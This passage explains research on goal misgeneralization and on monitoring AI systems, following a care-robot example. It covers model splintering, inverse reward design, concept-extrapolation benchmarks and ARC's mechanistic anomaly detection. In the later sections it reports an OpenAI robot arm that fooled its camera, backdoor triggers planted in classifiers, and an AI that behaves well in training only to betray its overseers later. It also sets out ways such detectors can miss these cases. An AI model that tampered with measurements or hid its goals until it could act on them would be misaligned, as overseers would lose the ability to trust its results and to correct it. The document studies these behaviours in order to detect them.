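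He chooses φ by matching states according to how they behave, ignoring their names. A second map, ψ, goes from the old model to the new one. For every action, the agent should be able to translate a state into the old model with φ, predict the result there, translate it back with ψ, and get roughly what the new model predicts. The same should work in the other direction, and matching states should produce similar observations. A computer search looks for the two maps with the smallest total mismatch, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

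He tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. It believes the corridor has four positions, then discovers it has five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The best of ten searches matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and split the new middle position almost evenly between the two old inner ones. The right end kept a utility of 1 and every other position got 0, as most people would expect.

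If the goal had been the second position from the left, the same map would have given the five positions utilities of 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0. The middle position gets about half the full value because the old goal has two possible readings there, and averaging them hides the ambiguity.

The care robot could get a worse translation. A patient with an implant leaves her tablets in the cup, just as she did when she missed a dose. A map based on behaviour and observations would probably match the two situations, so the robot would count every morning as a failure. The method also covers only models with a finite number of states, and de Blanc says it is impractical for large ones.

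### One problem or two?

Stuart Armstrong has suggested that ontological crises and bad behaviour outside the training environment may be the same problem. In both cases, the agent relied on regular features of its world that are now absent, either because they turned out to be something other than the agent thought or because the new environment doesn't have them.

One reader disagreed, arguing that in an ontological crisis the features aren't missing and the agent just has to compute them differently. If it has kept labelled examples, it can use them to find the old concept in the new model. When behaviour outside the training environment instead reflects a limit on what anyone could infer from those examples, only new data helps.

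This distinction works for temperature, because an agent with records of warm and cold rooms can look for the quantum quantity that fits them. It doesn't work for the implant, which changes the concept and also exposes a gap in the data. In all the robot's records, a patient who swallowed her tablets also had the drug in her blood, so the records fit both goals equally well.

In the 2022 AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong places such cases on a continuum from the question of whether a repainted car is still a car to a change of ontology. The question about the car has one obvious answer, but the everyday concept of temperature has at least two modern successors: a physical quantity relating energy to entropy, and the sensation of feeling hot.

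*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) argues that such splits are common because human concepts outside mathematics refer to collections of correlated features. People once defined death as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and brain decay went with it. A police AI using that definition today would arrest heart transplant surgeons, because they stop their patients' hearts during surgery.

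### Models, refinements and splintering

Armstrong's formal account of model splintering describes a model as M = (F, E, Q), where

- F is the set of features, such as the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas;
- E is the set of environments, meaning the combinations of feature values for which the model is supposed to hold;
- Q gives probabilities, such as how likely a certain pressure is at a given volume and temperature.

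A new model M* = (F*, E*, Q*) is a refinement of M if it covers at least the same environments and its probabilities are at least as good, judged by some mix of accuracy and simplicity. A map q links new environments to their old counterparts, and several new environments can share the same counterpart. For example, "a litre of gas at standard temperature and pressure" becomes a litre of nitrogen or a litre of oxygen once the model distinguishes gases by the size of their molecules.

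Let R be a reward defined on the old model. A refactoring of R is a reward R* on the new model that agrees with it wherever the two models overlap:

R*(e*) = R(q(e*)).

Outside the overlap, R* can take any value, so there are usually many refactorings. In *Technical model refinement formalism*, Armstrong says a refinement splinters the reward if it has no unique natural refactoring. The worrying case is when several natural refactorings exist and assign different rewards to new situations.

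The robot's old model might contain only the cup and whether the patient took her tablets. Adding her blood level of the drug refines the model. "She took her tablets" and "she has enough of the drug in her blood" are both natural refactorings of the old reward, and they disagree once she has an implant.

### Rubes and bleggs

Armstrong works through an example borrowed from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Rubes are smooth red cubes that don't glow in the dark and contain palladium. Bleggs are furry blue eggs that glow and contain vanadium. A human who looks only at colour teaches an AI to recognise rubes, but the AI also notices shape, texture and glow. Its reward for calling an object a rube could be

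R* = α · red + β · smooth + γ · cube + δ · dark, with α + β + γ + δ = 1,

where each feature is 1 if the object has it and 0 otherwise. Every rube in training scores 1 and every blegg 0, whatever the weights are. Even a reward of cube + 0.5 · smooth + 0.5 · dark − red fits perfectly, although it penalises the colour that the human had in mind. It keeps working as long as the features stay together. If they come apart, a smooth, dark, blue cube scores 2 and a furry, glowing, red egg scores −1.

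Now suppose the AI learns to detect metals. All the rubes in training contained palladium, but many rubes elsewhere contain vanadium. The table compares three goals that fit the training data.

| Object | Find red things | Find cubes | Find palladium | Do the goals agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rube | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Ordinary blegg | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Reddish-purple rube with palladium | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
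| Rube with vanadium | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| Red egg with vanadium | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |

A density test on the AI's original features would accept the rube with vanadium, because it looks like any other rube. It might also flag the purplish rube for its unusual colour, even though all three goals count it as a rube. Comparing the goals is more useful for both objects.

The AI has to compare each new model with its model from training, not with its most recent one. Suppose that in training all red things are cubes and all cubes are red, but the AI's first model includes only colour. In a wider environment, it naturally extends its goal to "find red things". When it later adds shape to its model, the goal still seems clear. Each step looks harmless, but the training data never distinguished red things from cubes. A series of small updates could lose a variable in the same way, without any of them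 raising an alarm.

### A threshold on reward instead of probability

Armstrong also proposes a way to measure the disagreement. Give each candidate reward r a weight f(r), which is higher if r is simple and fits the training labels well. Let m(r) be the most reward the agent could expect if it pursued r alone. Then

disagreement = Σ f(r) · m(r) − m(Σ f(r) · r).

If the weights add up to 1, the first term is how well the agent could expect to do if someone were about to tell it the right goal, and the second is the best it could expect to do without being told. The difference is how much the agent could expect to gain from being told.

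Suppose the care robot gives equal weight to two goals, getting the cup onto the table and getting the tablets into the patient. It can deliver the cup or call a nurse. Wherever the patient is, the nurse gets the tablets into her 90% of the time.

| Morning | Delivering: cup goal | Delivering: tablets goal | Calling: cup goal | Calling: tablets goal | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
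| Green walls | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Visibly empty bed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

In the empty room, the robot would get 0.95 on average if it knew the right goal, and 0.5 at best if it acted without knowing. It should therefore ask about the goal if asking would reduce what it gets by less than 0.45. The designers still need a threshold, but it depends on what is at stake, and the robot doesn't have to calculate how improbable the image is.

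AIXI would not treat a change in its picture of the world as special. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and adjusts their probabilities, so Armstrong points out that moving from classical to quantum physics is the same kind of step as any other update. Suppose an agent of this type gives 99.9% probability to an old theory, under which each observation is a coin toss, and 0.1% to a new theory that predicts each one correctly. After 20 observations, it gives 99.9% to the new theory. The run has a surprisal of only 6.9 nats, compared with the 13.9 expected under the old theory, so a low-probability test wouldn't flag the change either.

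### Planning for the worst candidate

A robot can also use several possible rewards to plan cautiously. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward that a designer writes down as evidence about what she wants, given the environment she had in mind. They write a reward as a list of weights w on features, and assume that

P(written reward | true reward w) ∝ exp(β · w·φ̃),

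where φ̃ is the average feature values of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, and β is how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

They tested this in a grid world called Lavaland, where a robot has to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The training map has no lava, so the weight on lava makes no difference to behaviour there and the written reward says nothing about it. The robot samples many plausible rewards and chooses the route that does best under the worst of them:

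chosen route = the route that maximises (the lowest reward for that route under any sampled w).

Suppose a shortcut through lava is worth 1 point, and the sampled weights would add −10, 0 or +10 points for crossing it. Those three values average zero, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut, while the cautious robot goes around because it plans for the worst case of −10.

Another test resembles the rubes and bleggs. Two sensors agreed about the terrain in training, but on the new map, one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors registered as one. The approach also worked when the robot had 50 raw measurements of each square and no feature for lava. It worked less well when a classifier with categories only for dirt, grass and targets sorted each square first.

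Worst-case planning needs a reference point, because adding the same constant to a feature everywhere can change which option has the best worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by comparing each reward with its value for the average training features. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the general aim as choosing actions for which the possible rewards vary little.

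The drawback of this caution is that the robot avoids anything new that might be bad, including, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, a giant pot of gold. It might also avoid the green room. If wall colour is one of the features and never varied in training, its weight is as uncertain as the weight on lava, and worst-case planning would behave much like a test for anything unprecedented. The green walls caused no disagreement in the care robot's table only because someone had left wall colour out of both goals.

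### Asking which goal was meant

An agent can ask about uncertain situations instead of avoiding them. To do so, it first has to generate the possible goals, and Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, built a test of that step. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes the test, which uses pictures of faces with a word written across them. In the labelled pictures, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" and every other face has "SAD", so a classifier could learn to recognise either the expressions or the words. A second, unlabelled set also contains smiling faces marked "SAD" and unsmiling ones marked "HAPPY". The task is to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words, without being told in which unlabelled pictures the word and the expression conflict.

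The scoring uses equal numbers of all four combinations. If both classifiers use only the word, one is always right and the other is right half the time, so they average 75%. The best method at the launch scored 92.5% when a tenth of the unlabelled pictures were mixed. The agent then needs one answer from a human about a mixed picture. That answer identifies the intended goal, so it is more useful than a label for a single strange image. Armstrong and colleagues applied the same idea, which they call concept extrapolation, to the coin-collecting agent in *CoinRun*.

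Koen Holtman, an AI safety researcher, thought the test had little to do with out-of-distribution problems and was closer to clustering. A program could sort the unlabelled pictures into four groups, find the two that match the labelled data, and assign the other two in both possible ways. The developers replied that they meant the test as a toy model for monitoring systems in use, where engineers need help when features that used to occur together no longer do.

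Holtman's description also shows that the method needs a group to contain enough pictures to stand out. If a patient is away on one morning in a thousand, mixed cases would be far rarer for the robot than the one in ten behind the 92.5% figure. The developers say they ultimately want a method that works from a single image, or even from one the system only predicts.

Asking can also fail because people have no answer. Armstrong distinguishes preferences people have but haven't fully expressed from preferences that are undefined. The staff can say at once that tablets in an empty room are useless, but they may need to consult a doctor or write a new policy before deciding what the robot should do for a patient with an implant.

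### When the input changes but the model doesn't

Holtman's main objection concerns the link between splintering and distributional shift. Suppose a classifier trains only on pictures of black cats and white dogs, and learns to tell them apart by colour. Then it receives pictures of white cats and black dogs. These are clearly out of distribution, but the classifier's features and probabilities stay the same, so its model has not been refined. Holtman therefore suggests that splintering is something a system does to itself, whereas going out of distribution happens to it. He also allows for a broader reading on which either event can cause splintering.

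When Armstrong asked why the distinction matters, Holtman answered that changes in the environment and changes inside the system call for different precautions. Designers can deal with a changing environment by improving the environment or detecting the change. To prevent harmful changes inside the system, they have to alter how it learns. Both agreed that the options may be similar once something has gone wrong.

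The formal definitions do cover the cats and dogs example. *Technical model refinement formalism* counts a change as a refinement when the features stay the same and only the set of environments grows, as in moving from training to a wider test. "Black means cat" and "cat-shaped means cat" are then two refactorings that disagree about a white cat. But Holtman is right about what happens in practice, because an ordinary classifier has kept only the colour rule and has nothing to compare it with. An agent has to keep the alternatives and check them against each new input, even when its model seems to be working.

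### Which goals count as natural?

Without some restriction on the candidates, every situation splinters the reward. Armstrong imagines a world with a billion rubes, a trillion bleggs and one extra ordinary rube. "Count red objects" and "count red objects except that one" agree on everything in training but disagree about the extra rube. To rule out the second goal, he requires refactorings to be natural, but *Technical model refinement formalism* defines "natural" only by "some naturalness or simplicity properties".

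Sometimes the unnatural goal is the right one. A reader described a factory manager who keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. A sorting robot should leave them alone, so its goal needs an exception for those two objects.

Simplicity also depends on which features the agent starts with, much as density depends on the choice of coordinates. Armstrong says that the formalism doesn't integrate features well and that it makes transitions between models hard to understand. He also told AXRP that it may be too general, because it is easy to construct examples where a concept extends well and others where it doesn't.

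New data can help to choose the candidates. Armstrong's example is a picture with one handwritten digit above another, where the digits are always both 0 or both 1. People see the upper and lower digits as two features, but any curve or stroke would also distinguish the pictures. If the system later sees a 0 above a 1, the useful division is between top and bottom. If it sees digits whose left and right halves don't match, a different division becomes useful. In the care home, an empty bed between white walls would separate the patient from the wall colour. But the robot can learn this only after such a morning, and only if its camera shows that the bed is empty.

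### When every goal leaves out the patient

Suppose the robot considers three goals: a cup on the table, a logged delivery and an empty tray. All three are satisfied in the empty room, so the disagreement is zero. Adding more combinations of the same three features wouldn't change this. As with an ensemble of similar networks, agreement shows only that the candidates have something in common.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They say their method can't be expected to work unless the candidates include a reasonable approximation of the true reward. They give the example of describing each terrain in Lavaland by its red, green and blue values. A weighted sum of those values probably couldn't express what the designer wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which builds on their work, also assumes features that someone specified by hand or the system learned in some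 other way. If those features omit the patient, so does every candidate reward.

Comparing the goals fails when the robot doesn't know that the patient is gone, even if one of the goals depends on her. On the morning after the ambulance came, the heaped blanket makes the robot 99.99% sure that she is in bed. Delivering the cup then seems best for both the cup goal and the tablets goal, so their disagreement is zero. The robot would do better to compare the goals beforehand, for an imagined empty room. If the staff tell it that only swallowed tablets count, it has a reason to check for the patient before each delivery.

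To imagine that room, the robot needs a feature for the patient. It could look for one by searching its old training images for anything that was present at every successful delivery. The search would find the patient, but also the white walls, the lamp and the table, and the robot would have to ask about each of them.

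## Can the agent's internal processing reveal a lost variable?

The agent's internal processing can reveal a lost variable if its network represents that variable and has some evidence of the loss. Some monitors check whether the features a task needs are active. Mechanistic anomaly detection checks whether the network reached its output in the usual way. Unlike a feature distance, neither approach adds up everything unusual about the features, so in principle both could ignore the green walls.

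### Checking for the features a task needs

A camera-based landing system has to find the corners of a runway in an image. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network to do this and built a monitor that discards its answer when the features it relies on are missing. They call such an image out of model scope, a term that Guérin and colleagues had defined by whether the model gets the input right. The monitor works as follows:

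1. The network divides an image into 16 × 16 patches and describes each patch with a list of 384 numbers, its embedding.
2. An algorithm finds 512 components, which are directions in the space of embeddings, such that a weighted sum of at most eight of them roughly reproduces the embedding of any patch.
3. The designers sort the components into content, which should reflect the task, and style, which should reflect incidental things like haze or colour.
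4. For a new image, the monitor averages the patch embeddings, giving most weight to the patches that the network used to locate the corners. It then finds which components are active in the average.

The training images came from four sources, two simulators and two collections of satellite pictures, and the sorting depends on how evenly each component is active across them. Unevenness is measured as the standard deviation of the component's four activation rates divided by their mean. Rates of 9, 10, 10 and 11% give 0.07, while rates of 2, 3, 5 and 30% give about 1.2, although both sets average 10%. The half of the components with the lowest values count as content. In the examples that Valentin and colleagues inspected, content components responded to things like runway markings and the edges of the tarmac, and style components to textures and rendering faults.

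The monitor then computes

probability that the image is in scope = σ(b + Σ βⱼaⱼ),

where aⱼ is 1 if component j is active and 0 otherwise, and σ converts any number into a probability. The constant b can't be positive and the weights βⱼ can't be negative, so each active component can only raise the probability. If no component with a positive weight is active, the probability is at most 50%.

The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96 with only 34 of the 512 components. Of those 34, 78% were content, compared with the 50% expected from a random choice. The fitting procedure didn't use information about which components were content, so this is some evidence that the sorting identified features relevant to the task.

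However, Valentin and colleagues made the out-of-scope images artificially, by cropping ordinary ones so that all four runway corners fell outside the picture. The monitor learned from labelled examples of the same kind, which designers don't have for a loss they haven't foreseen. Cropping also removes many runway features together, whereas a patient can disappear while the bed, table and lamp remain.

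In a weighted sum, the remaining features can make up for the missing one. Suppose b is −3, the components for the patient, the bed and the table each have a weight of 2, and the one for the lamp has a weight of 1. When all four are active, the sum is 4 and the probability is 98%. Without the patient, the sum is 2 and the probability is still 88%. Designers could require the patient's component to be active, but only if they already knew that she matters.

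The sorting can't show them this, because it measures how stable a component is across image sources. If the care robot had trained in rooms of four different colours, wall colour would probably count as style, and the monitor could ignore the green paint. But a lamp that stood in every room would count as content, just like the patient. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that components for clear skies would similarly be misclassified as content if all four of their sources showed clear skies. They leave it to future work to specify formally which components should be content.

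### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center, introduced mechanistic anomaly detection in the center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. His example is a diamond in a vault with several cameras, and a model that predicts very well what the cameras will show over the next hour. In every training case, the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault.

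In a new case, the model again predicts a picture of the diamond, but this time a thief is going to replace it with a fake. The predicted picture is ordinary, so a density test won't flag it, but the explanation for the prediction has changed. In training, the camera showed a diamond because a stable object kept reflecting light in the same way, whereas here it will show one because the thief has copied the diamond's appearance.

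In measurement tampering, an AI system makes a measurement look good without achieving what the measurement stands for. Neyman's *Heuristic Arguments* gives an example from OpenAI, where researchers tried to train a robot arm to grasp a ball. The arm learned to position itself in front of the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball.

To define a mechanistic anomaly, let f(x) be a number computed from the model's output, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear safe. Let D be a set of trusted training inputs and x* a new input. The deviation to be explained is

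f(x*) − (average of f over D).

The new case is anomalous if the mechanisms that explain why f varies within D account for too little of this deviation. This definition doesn't use the probability of x*. As Christiano points out, a model can process an outlier normally and an unremarkable input abnormally.

### What the model has to know

A test of internal processing can't detect a lost variable if the network receives the same inputs as usual, and neither can any other score computed from the observations. The diamond example avoids this problem because the model predicts the picture from other information, some of which is about the thief.

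On the morning after the ambulance came, the care robot had only the image of a heaped blanket, so the test would find nothing wrong. Suppose the robot also had a world model and received the hospital's list of admissions. The model might still predict that the camera would show a heaped blanket, but its explanation, that the patient left in a hurry, would be unusual even though the image was ordinary.

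The center's proposal therefore assumes that if every explanation of the model's behaviour in training also applies to the new input, the model doesn't know that anything unusual is happening. If this assumption is true, the test can reveal what the model knows but can't supply evidence the model lacks.

An agent's usual reason for an action can also be the wrong one. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun, the agents probably ran to the end of the level for the same reason as in training. If the care robot learned to deliver whenever it sees the table, it delivers to a visibly empty bed for its usual reason. Designers would have to apply the test to an output whose normal explanation involves the patient, such as a prediction that the nurse will record the tablets as taken.

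### How rare a reason has to be

Even a carefully chosen training set may contain a few cases of tampering, so a complete explanation of the training data could include tampering as one of the reasons. The Alignment Research Center suggests handling this with a limit ε, chosen to be larger than the share of training cases that have a bad explanation. In the simplest version, each case has exactly one reason, and reason k accounts for a share pₖ of the training cases. A set of reasons S could be the complete set of good ones if

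Σ pₖ over the reasons in S ≥ 1 − ε.

The test flags a new case if any such set leaves out the reason behind it. The table uses made-up shares to show the result for three limits.

| Why the diamond appears on camera | Share of training cases | ε = 0.05% | ε = 0.5% | ε = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 98.9% | accept | accept | accept |
| A guard stops the thief | 1% | accept | accept | flag |
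| The picture is false | 0.1% | accept | flag | flag |

With ε at 0.5%, the test gets all three right. It accepts false pictures if ε is too small and flags the guard's honest work if ε is too large.

This is still a test for low probability, but it measures the probability of the reason for an output instead of the whole input. In the density test, variation in the rest of the image obscured the patient's absence. That variation would no longer matter if designers could isolate the reason for a prediction.

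The test raises false alarms when a behaviour has many small causes. If 10,000 equally common reasons could explain the picture, each would have a share of 0.01%, and with ε at 0.5% the test would flag every ordinary case. Christiano thinks these false alarms are manageable, for example by making ε smaller.

### Experiments with unusual processing

Nobody can yet produce the full explanations that the proposal needs, so experiments use simpler signs of how a model processes its input. In 2023, Roger and colleagues built early benchmarks for measurement tampering. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) describes these as generated stories with questions, the true answers and the outcome of a fallible measurement. The training data includes trusted cases where the measurement is known to match the truth, and the task is to detect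 false measurements in other cases.

Johnston and colleagues trained two language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another. The questions covered arithmetic, capital cities, the sentiment of a text and other topics. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the "correct" names, then had to pick out the faulty-rule cases among hard questions with names they hadn't seen. The normal test cases therefore also differed from the examples the detectors had learned from, much as a harmless green room differs from a white one.

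One detector combines the Mahalanobis distance of the model's activations with the direction in which new activations vary unusually widely. It averaged an AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral 7B but only 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. These figures come from a setting where detectors could also learn from unlabelled test cases, and detectors without access to those cases did modestly worse. On Llama, average scores for every topic outside arithmetic were below 0.8, and many were close to chance. No detector worked for all models and tasks.

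The Mistral result held even for questions where the faulty rule happens to give the correct answer (AUROC 0.926), so the detector was not just recognising wrong answers. However, it may have been recognising names. Detection was often much easier in an earlier version of the data with only one name per group, which suggests that the detector could identify the group from the name. The prompts in the newer version still contain different names, so the experiment doesn't show that a detector can separate cases whose inputs look alike.

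Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid analysing activations. Their method tests whether a new output depends on the same weights as outputs that people trust:

1. Collect a small set of inputs that the model handles normally.
2. Make many small random changes to the model's weights. After each change, record the loss on every trusted input and on the new input. For the new input, count the model's original answer as correct, since nobody has a label for it.
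3. Calculate how closely the loss on the new input rises and falls with the losses on the trusted inputs. Flag the new input if the average correlation is low.

Suppose that on ordinary mornings the care robot's decision to deliver depends on weights that detect the patient. Damaging those weights makes all the ordinary decisions less certain together. If one decision depends on something else, its loss won't rise and fall with theirs.

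Keenan and colleagues tested the method mainly on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone plants during training. For example, a small checkerboard in the corner might make a classifier label any picture "airplane". Across seven kinds of backdoor and four image datasets, the method averaged 0.93 on a standard rating of defences, compared with 0.83 for the next best. On language models, its AUROC was at least 0.98 for every kind of backdoor tested. Keenan and colleagues describe their evidence on OOD images as preliminary.

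Backdoors are convenient for research because the anomalous mechanism is known, but they differ from a lost variable. Keenan and colleagues explain their results by arguing that a backdoor has to use combinations of weights that hardly affect normal performance, because ordinary testing would otherwise expose it. An agent that runs past a misplaced coin is probably using the same weights that earned its reward in training. Its loss should then follow the trusted losses closely, and the method would accept the output.

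### When a new reason is harmless

Christiano raises what may be the most serious objection. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in training, a clever new defence against a thief is also an unusual reason for the diamond to appear on camera, so the test might flag it just as readily as a false picture. A reader of Christiano (2022) replied that in the typical important case, we want an AI to do things for unusual reasons.

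David Matolcsi, who worked at the Alignment Research Center until January 2025, develops the objection in a series of posts that the center's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends. He imagines a thief who attacks with a swarm of tiny robots, and an AI that builds its own swarm to stop them. The diamond stays in the vault, but it is hard to say whether it stays there for the usual reason. He expects false alarms even when a thief brings a somewhat different drill, while his former colleagues expected them only in stranger cases. He adds that the disagreement may not be meaningful yet, because no working algorithm exists to settle it.

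The care robot has the same problem with the implant. Suppose its designers use a daily blood test to check that the patient has enough of the drug. In training, the result was normal because she had swallowed her tablets, but now it is normal because of the implant, so the anomaly test would flag it every morning.

False alarms like this are acceptable in some uses. If a nurse can look into each unfamiliar reason, she needs to do so only once for the implant, and can then add those mornings to the trusted set. This doesn't work if the agent has to act immediately or if people can't tell whether the new reason is a good one.

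Christiano also suggests using a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. The camera and the plate agree in training because both depend on the diamond being there. A new defence keeps the diamond in place, so their agreement still has that cause. A thief tampers with each sensor separately, so their agreement then has a different cause. The test would consider only explanations that account for nearly all of the agreement in training and for each sensor's reading in the new case. It would flag the case if one of these explanations left the new agreement unexplained. Christiano expects this to happen with tampering but not with a new defence, though he had mostly set the idea aside until the theory of explanations was further along.

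For the care robot, the sensors could be the blood test and a blood-pressure cuff, if the drug lowers blood pressure. Both readings depend on the drug being in the patient's blood, whether it came from tablets or an implant, so an out-of-distribution test based on these readings should accept the implant. It should flag a morning when the laboratory mixes up two samples and the cuff repeats an old reading. But this works only because the designers chose sensors that depend on the drug. If they had chosen the weight of the cup and a count of the remaining tablets, the common cause would be the tablets leaving the cup, and every morning with the implant would look like a failed delivery.

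According to Matolcsi, the center later considered a related idea that relies on tampering being fragile. Removing half of the actions from an honest plan to guard the diamond may let the thief succeed, but the cameras will all show that the diamond is gone. Removing half of the actions from a plan to tamper with the cameras may leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty vault. Predicted disagreement between the cameras would therefore be a sign of tampering. Matolcsi objects that an honest AI may have to protect the cameras from a thief who is tampering with them. Removing half of its actions would leave some cameras unprotected, so the readings would disagree and the test would flag the honest plan. He reports that the center agreed that this was a weakness and had no solution.

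### How finely to describe a reason

Christiano hopes the method could also catch an AI that behaves well in training only so it can pursue another goal later. Matolcsi doubts this, because such an AI arguably acts for the same reason throughout, which is to gain more power. The method would miss the betrayal if it described the AI's reasons that broadly, and describing them more narrowly would raise false alarms about harmless changes.

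Christiano's post partly answers this, because the definition concerns what makes the outputs vary. In training, the decision to answer honestly stays fixed and the answers vary with what the AI believes, whereas during a betrayal they vary with its strategy. These are different mechanisms even if the ultimate goal never changes. This seems right about the definition, but it doesn't show that a method sensitive enough to detect the difference would avoid flagging a new drill.

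Matolcsi also asks which facts an explanation may take for granted. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because the words often occur together, with no deeper reason. But if an explanation can take such facts about the data as given, it might also take as given that the model behaves well when asked, and so leave out the reasoning behind the good behaviour. A researcher at the center replied in 2026 that the method should prefer simple facts. The link between two names is simple, while the claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself. The center now aims to explain all of a model's internal computation and take only facts about its data as given.

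No one knows yet whether such explanations can be found, and Matolcsi worries more about this than about any of the theoretical objections. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano calls it the likely bottleneck. He is confident that good explanations of neural networks exist, but thinks it more likely than not that finding them is much harder than training the networks. He puts the chance of achieving the Alignment Research Center's most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. Anomaly detection is no longer essential to those goals, since the center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists it as optional. Christiano thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance the center will find out within 6 to 12 months.
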